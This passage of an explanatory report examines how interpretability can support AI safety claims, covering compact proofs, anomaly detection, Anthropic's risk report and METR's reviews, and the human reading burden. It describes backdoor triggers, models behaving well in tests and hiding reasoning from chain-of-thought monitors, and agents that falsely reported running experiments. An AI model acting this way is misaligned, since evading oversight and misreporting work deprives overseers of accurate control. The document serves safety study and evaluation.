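The researchers trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention head and no MLP layers, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers wanted to prove that a model's accuracy over all possible inputs is at least some number *b*. The simplest proof is to run the model on all 16.8 million inputs. This gives the exact accuracy, but the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, and it was feasible only for sequences of up to four numbers.

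To shorten the proof, the researchers first worked out how the models solved the task. The attention head gives about 3.4 times as much weight to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Because attention takes a weighted average, the researchers could show that a model that is right on certain simpler sequences must also be right on the original sequence. For 50, 12, 31, 8, they could check sequences such as 50, 12, 12, 8 and 50, 31, 31, 8, which contain at most three different numbers. Many original sequences share the same simpler ones, so the researchers had far fewer sequences to check.

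An even shorter proof also replaces parts of the computation with their main pattern, such as "more attention to larger numbers", and bounds the effect of everything else.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

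The guarantee gets weaker as the proof gets shorter because the explanation is only approximately true. An ablation test might use average values for the unexplained parts, but a proof has to assume the worst possible values. When Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same type, they found tighter guarantees for models that the explanation fitted more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations. A program takes the model's weights and the explanation and calculates a worst-case bound. A better explanation gives a tighter bound with less computation.

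Showing that something is absent requires assuming the worst about everything unread, which makes the guarantee weak. The 95.3% accuracy guarantee leaves about 790,000 inputs on which the model might be wrong, while the real models are wrong on about 13,000. Testing 100 random inputs and finding no errors would give a tighter bound on the error rate, 3% instead of 4.7%, but with 95% confidence instead of certainty.

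The problem gets worse as approximations build up. In a model with only one layer, the researchers approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined. Their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that in many cases there is no short, readable reason why small errors don't build up across layers.

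A proof also needs a precise statement of what to prove, such as "the model outputs the largest number". Nobody has a formal definition of "has no hidden objective". Even a proof method that took little compute and gave tight bounds would help only with absence claims that someone can state formally, such as a limit on how often an automatic detector would mark the model's output as catastrophic.

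### Arguments that can be wrong

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst-case assumption with a more typical one, and cite 2022 work on heuristic arguments by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center. A heuristic argument treats quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

An error bound can be much smaller if it assumes that errors are random and independent instead of assuming the worst case. Suppose 10,000 small errors each push a result up or down by one unit. The total is 10,000 if they all push the same way, but typically about 100 if their directions are random and independent. A guarantee that is useless in the worst case may therefore be informative when independence is assumed.

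A new observation can overturn a heuristic argument, which can't happen to a correct proof. This drawback matters a lot for hidden mechanisms such as backdoors. A backdoor works because parts of the model that seem unrelated act together when the trigger appears. An argument that assumes these parts are independent will be reassuring only because it missed the connection. The argument is therefore only as trustworthy as the search for connections behind it, and that search may also have missed something. The centre hopes that algorithms can do this search, but its difficulty with a 432-parameter model suggests that they are far from being able to do it for a language model.

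The centre has also proposed a less demanding use of explanations, called mechanistic anomaly detection. Researchers first explain why a model behaves as it does on a set of trusted inputs. When the model is in use, an automatic check tests whether the same explanation accounts for each new output, and flags the output if it doesn't.

Suppose a model predicts that a security camera will show a diamond in its case. Normally it predicts this because the diamond is there. One day it makes the same prediction because someone has tampered with the camera. The check is meant to detect that the reason for the prediction has changed, even though the output still looks harmless.

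With a method like this, nobody would have to prove beforehand that the model contains no rare trigger. The check would have to catch the trigger when it fires, soon enough for someone to block the result. It would then be enough to show that a particular output was produced in the usual way, which is a narrower claim than the absence of any trigger.

The method would miss any harmful mechanism that was already active on the trusted inputs, just as Wu and Che's atlas could classify a danger shared by all its reference models as normal. It could also raise many false alarms, because models often receive harmless inputs that are new to them. It also needs a good explanation of the normal behaviour, which researchers can't yet produce for large models.

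### Settling for a layer of defence

Nanda doesn't expect interpretability to establish that something is absent from a model. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda rejects the idea that researchers who interpret a network can be confident that it isn't deceptive, and doesn't think any field of safety research should promise that. But Nanda thinks finding deceptive AI "mediumly reliably" would still be incredibly helpful as one of several safeguards. The accompanying summary suggests aiming to detect 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time.

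Those figures would mean detecting about 81% of them overall, far too few to support a claim of absence. Detection at that rate could still be valuable as one safeguard among several. If three safeguards each miss a fifth of dangerous cases independently, only 0.8% of cases get past all three. If the same trick defeats all three, 20% still get through. A model that recognises tests could do this by behaving well in every evaluation and writing innocent-looking reasoning.

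A new safeguard is most useful if it fails for different reasons from the existing ones. This is a good reason to use tools that read a model's internals, even unreliable ones, because they can sometimes detect what the model doesn't write down. Nanda also puts a lot of weight on the written chain of thought, and asks whether a model could carry out a difficult plan, such as sabotaging code, without revealing it there. Nanda calls this evidence convenient but fragile, and it has since become less dependable because recent models are better at reasoning without writing it down.

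This position is more realistic than the hope of finding every dangerous feature, but it gives a different kind of result. A developer can conclude that a deceptive model would probably have been caught, and use that to estimate the remaining risk. The estimate is only as good as the measurements of how often each layer fails, and researchers have mostly made these measurements on models with planted behaviour.

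### Anthropic's absence claim and METR's review

Developers already have to make absence claims, with the evidence they have. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes the claim that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the models it covers. It supports this with four narrower claims:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
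- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The specific training processes used for these models are somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- Anthropic's alignment assessment of the models makes it unlikely.

Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they wouldn't all fail together. But a model that was good at hiding its aims could do well in the alignment assessment, and the earlier models whose record supports the first claim could also have been hiding theirs.

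The claim is easier to defend because it covers only "pervasive" misalignment, which affects most of what a model does and so should show up in a fairly small sample unless the model hides it. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, Anthropic makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low. The listed limitations include that such misalignment may be harder to find than expected and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company's rating for the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

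In October, METR published an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

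The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but Jurkovic and colleagues write that the company made no redactions and that their conclusions didn't change during publication.

In an earlier review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but called several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak. METR relied partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This kind of evidence is less affected by models recognising tests, because the use is real. But it can rule out only failures common enough to have happened by then and visible enough for someone to have noticed.

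In both reviews, METR accepted the conclusion about risk but not that Anthropic had shown its models to be free of misalignment. A model that can't do much damage may be safe to use even if nobody knows what its goals are. That argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and more capable models may also be better at hiding the evidence reviewers would need instead.

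## How the choice changes the human reading burden

The choice between exhaustive and question-driven reading greatly affects the reading burden, which is the human time and understanding needed to get from a model's internals to a safety conclusion. Showing by reading alone that something is absent from a model would require reading the whole model, while showing that something is present may take only a few hours with one prompt.

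### A rough cost model

Both costs are simple products:

exhaustive hours = units × time per unit + links × time per link

question-driven hours = questions × prompts per question × hours per prompt

Of the inputs below, the number of features is a real count from the largest replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the hours per prompt are a rough published estimate, and the rest are invented for illustration.

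| What people read | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature | 30 million × 1 minute | 500,000 |
| Ten links for each feature | 300 million × 10 seconds | about 830,000 |
| Answers to 20 questions | 20 × 10 prompts × 2 hours | 400 |

At 40 hours a week, 500,000 hours is about 240 working years, not counting time spent reading links. The 20 questions would take one person ten weeks. Exhaustive reading would still take longer if any of these inputs were wrong by a factor of five.

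Exhaustive reading takes longer as models get larger, and much of it may need repeating for each new model, while the time for question-driven reading grows with each extra question or prompt. At two hours per prompt, it would take 250,000 prompts, or 12,500 for each of the 20 questions, to use up the 500,000 hours.

A company could in principle hire 240 people and finish reading the features in a year, but each person would then know about 125,000 features and still not understand the model.

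### Where the two hours come from

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that reading a circuit takes "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. An estimate from a podcast about the public tools for drawing circuit graphs is about two hours for an experienced circuit tracer. Both are practitioners' estimates rather than timed studies, and there seems to be no newer measurement. In August 2026, Patel and colleagues still took their figure of one to two hours from Anthropic's 2025 work.

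Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* describes a service that draws a graph in a few seconds, and its users had made almost 5,000. At two hours per graph, one person working full time would need nearly five years to read them all.

The two-hour figure is also for an easy case. A graph explains one output token, so explaining every token of a 400-token answer would take 400 graphs, or 800 hours. Researchers avoid this by picking the token that matters, such as the "I" that begins Haiku's refusals. Picking the right token is harder in a long transcript from an AI agent, where the decision may have happened thousands of tokens before the harmful action.

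Software can now do much of the grouping and labelling. Patel and colleagues compared their automatic groups with human ones on 15 graphs. A language model was given a group's description and had to pick out which of ten features belonged to the group. It succeeded 81% of the time with automatic groups of roughly the same size as the human ones, 67% with the human groups, and 22% with random groups. In a similar comparison on the Dallas task, *ADAG* found that human and automatic labels predicted what drives a group of neurons about equally well (correlations of 0.78 and 0.77), and that automatic labels were better at predicting the group's effect on the output (0.81 against 0.65).

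Annotating even a dense graph this way costs only about 60 cents, so the 200 graphs in the cost model would cost about $120. But a label that predicts a feature's activity well may not help anyone answer a safety question.

### How far one reading carries over

The time estimate allows two hours for every prompt, as if nothing learned on one prompt helped with the next. Ten prompts would take little longer than one if circuits carried over perfectly, but might be far too few if they didn't carry over at all.

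Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, studied this with the task in which a model must work out that John gave the drink to Mary. For each prompt, their method traces which earlier components caused an attention head to attend where it did, and what signal they sent. The researchers varied the order of the names and used 15 wordings, then used an algorithm to group the circuits by similarity.

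In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, one for each order of the names, and the wording hardly mattered. In Pythia-160M, an open model of similar size, they fell into a larger number of small groups that depended on the wording. A reader could cover the GPT-2 small circuits with about two readings but would need more for Pythia, and could not have known this before tracing the circuits.

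GPT-2 small uses the same attention head to copy the right name to the output in both groups of sentences, but the head receives different signals in each. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", earlier heads mark Kelly as the second item in a pair, and the copying head uses that mark to find the name. When the right name comes first, the mark doesn't help, and the head relies on vaguer cues about sentence structure. Someone who had studied the circuit only on the first kind of sentence would be right about which head copies the name but wrong about how it finds the name in the other kind.

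Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested carry-over more directly in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They made variants of four simple tasks, found a circuit for each variant, and ran it on the other variants. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that carried over in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. In one task, the prompt listed which object was in which box and then asked about one box. A circuit found on questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's normal performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth object.

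These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because 101 of the 136 pairs came from the box task. When the model only had to continue a repeated sequence, all nine pairs carried over in both directions.

Finding one circuit for a large mixed set of prompts doesn't solve the problem either. When Rai and colleagues mixed the box questions with addition problems, they found a single circuit that did well on both tasks, although a circuit found on either task alone failed on the other. A reader could easily have mistaken the combined circuit for one mechanism.

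A reader can also make the opposite mistake and study many circuits that share one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five small models, using words that ranged from rare to common. The circuits looked specialised for rare or common words, but they worked about equally well on both. Even repeated runs with words of similar frequency gave different circuits. In all but the smallest model, the part that most of the circuits shared was enough for at least 99% of their performance. At two hours per circuit, a reader who studied all 15 circuits for one model would have spent 30 hours on essentially the same mechanism.

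The best way to decide whether a new prompt needs a new reading is to run the old circuit on it rather than compare circuit diagrams. Software can do this without human labels. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that when a circuit didn't carry over to a new way of writing a problem, the model's ability didn't either. A circuit that did carry over was a less certain sign that the model would succeed.

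Research on subject–verb agreement suggests that how researchers find a circuit also affects how well it generalises. The circuit in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) carried over to other sentence patterns, natural sentences and unfamiliar verbs, but failed on one of the changes tested, an adverb placed before the verb. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), by contrast, found a separate circuit for each sentence, and one sentence's circuit pushed GPT-2 in the wrong direction on another. Attribution graphs also come from single prompts, so readers have reason to be careful about generalising from one graph.

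All of this work used simple tasks and fairly small models, so nobody knows how well the findings carry over to the circuits behind deception or refusal. They do suggest that estimates of reading time should count families of prompts that share a mechanism, not individual prompts. Reading takes 80 hours if each of the 20 questions involves two families, and 2,000 hours if each involves 50. Nobody knows how many families are involved in a question like "does the model refuse every kind of harmful request?"

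### The work that remains for people

The model of human effort covers only reading. As software takes over more of the reading, people will spend a larger share of their time choosing questions, checking answers and judging what remains unread.

A badly chosen question wastes the 20 hours spent on it, and a reassuring answer to the wrong question can do harm. Nanda, Smith and colleagues explicitly made choosing problems carefully part of their new strategy. Better labels don't replace this skill. The AuditBench agents, for example, had the right clue but never asked the right question.

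Checking is difficult to automate because the agents that do the research can misreport it. The FAR.AI talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes agents that claimed to have run ablation experiments when their code showed they had not. The speaker's system checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same result when repeated, and whether its findings extend to new cases. The speaker argues that automation won't advance the field unless researchers also automate some of the evaluation, and that researchers don't yet have the tools to evaluate the automated evaluators.

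Unread graphs are a problem for automated searches too. Patel and colleagues cut about 2,000 hours of reading to about 20 by having a language model choose ten of 1,000 graphs for human review. Two of the ten were interesting. One of these came from a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North", which the model under study continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the prompt never mentioned water, and the model went on to name the Flathead River, so it may have been planning ahead. But a person reviewed only the ten selected graphs, so nobody knows how many interesting ones the filter discarded. That hardly matters to a researcher looking for examples, but it matters more than anything in the ten graphs to a reviewer looking for danger.

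### When software has explained every unit

Automation could make exhaustive labelling affordable. Patel and colleagues' price for a dense graph comes to about a tenth of a cent per feature, including the grouping. At that price, labelling all 30 million features would cost around $30,000, whereas people would need 500,000 hours to do it. The estimate is crude and leaves out the links, but AI agents already write neuron descriptions that predict activity fairly well. In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, tsogt argues that weaker models can interpret stronger ones, so researchers should automate the work now.

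Still, no person would know what was in the result. If each label had ten words, the list would have 300 million words. At 250 words a minute, reading it once would take almost ten working years, and the reader would have forgotten most of it by the end. People would have to search the finished map for answers to specific questions.

Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposed a system in January 2026 that would let people ask such questions without knowing anything about a model's internals. It is a plan for research and not a working system. The main example is a family doctor who has asked an AI model whether a patient should have surgery:

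1. The doctor asks which biological factors the model considered.
2. An "investigator" model, which works much like an activation oracle, reads the AI model's internal activity. It answers that the patient's heart condition and age mattered most, but that hair colour also played a part.
3. The doctor replies that hair colour shouldn't matter.
4. An AI agent chooses the tools, changes the model's weights to remove the influence of hair colour, and checks whether the change worked.

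Barez would judge an explanation by whether it helps experts catch errors. The proposed tests give experts predictions with planted mistakes and measure how many they find, how quickly, and how often an explanation leads them to reject a correct answer. This seems a much better standard than whether a label predicts a feature's activity, because it measures whether the explanation does what people need it to do.

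The doctor wouldn't need to know whether an answer came from a complete map or from an investigation that started when they asked. Exhaustive and question-driven reading could therefore end up giving people similar work. People would ask questions and decide what to do with the answers, and software would do the reading.

The two approaches would still support different conclusions. If a reviewer asks whether anything in the model represents blackmail, software can search every labelled unit in a complete map, including units that no test prompt activated. An investigation that starts from the model's activity on some prompts can't find those units. The complete map therefore gives stronger evidence that a concept is absent, though a list of labels still leaves out error nodes and combinations of units.

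### Trusting the system that answers

A doctor who can't read a model's internals has to trust the investigator. Barez proposes "calibrated trust", in which researchers would train the investigator on prompts whose properties they had set themselves, such as an instruction to answer as Harry Potter, so they would know which properties it can detect. This works for the kinds of properties it was trained on, but a hidden objective is most worrying when it is unlike anything researchers have thought to include.

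The correction step has a similar weakness. To remove the influence of hair colour, the agent may adjust the model's weights until the investigator answers "no" when asked whether hair colour matters. The agent then checks the result by asking the investigator the same question, so the model could pass even if the change only hid the influence from the investigator. Barez also plans to test the corrected model on varied patients and to look for substitutes, such as a date of birth that stands in for age. Those tests deserve more trust because they measure the model's behaviour.

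The doctor can also use independent medical knowledge to reject hair colour as a factor, and a security expert investigating a break-in knows what normal access looks like. A safety reviewer may lack this advantage, because nobody has comparable knowledge of what an honest model's motives look like from the inside. The reviewer could therefore read a fluent but wrong answer about a hidden objective and have no reason to doubt it.

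Investigators already face this problem with ordinary text. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. The AI agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments. METR's small team spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse them and, according to Hall and Thompson, finished with doubts about whether its own AI's reports were truthful. A person can at least check a transcript by reading the passage in question, whereas the original record of a network's internal activity is a list of numbers.

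Delegation is safer when the answer can be checked without relying on human judgement. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, give this as a reason for letting AI agents work on problems with public benchmarks. People can miss errors on tasks they can't supervise well. By the same reasoning, a reviewer can safely delegate much of the work behind a presence claim. If the system reports that a feature causes a refusal, the reviewer doesn't have to trust its explanation, because they can have someone suppress the feature in the original model and see whether the refusal stops. If the system reports that it found nothing, the reviewer has no such experiment to run.

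Reviewers can also spot-check the system, but that adds back some of the reading. Checking 100 answers at two hours each takes 200 hours, half the time needed for the original 20 questions. If all 100 were right, the sampling bound would still allow an error rate of up to 3%, and the bound would apply only to questions like the ones checked.

### Four safety tasks

An incident investigation must also produce a result that other people can understand. Lindsey describes public communication about the causes of misalignment as part of the Anthropic team's current work. An explanation that only an AI system can follow would not be enough, however accurate it was. By contrast, an automated proof that a model lacks some mechanism could be useful even if nobody could read it, provided people could trust the program that checked it.

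The human reading burden of an open search falls between these two. Software can do most of the reading, as a verbaliser did for the agents in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' study, but a person still has to test what it finds.

| Task | Reading it needs | Where human understanding limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining an incident | The model's activity around the decision, and a similar case in which it behaved well | Thinking of the possible causes, and explaining the answer to people outside the company |
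| Confirming a suspicion | The suspected mechanism, an intervention on it and a control | Stating the suspicion precisely enough that a test could refute it |
| Open search | An automated scan of many units and prompts, with people reading what it flags | Recognising which clues matter, and judging what the scan may have discarded |
| Certifying absence | Every unit and combination of units, on every possible input, including whatever the tools can't read | No person can take in the whole account, so people have to judge the system that read it |
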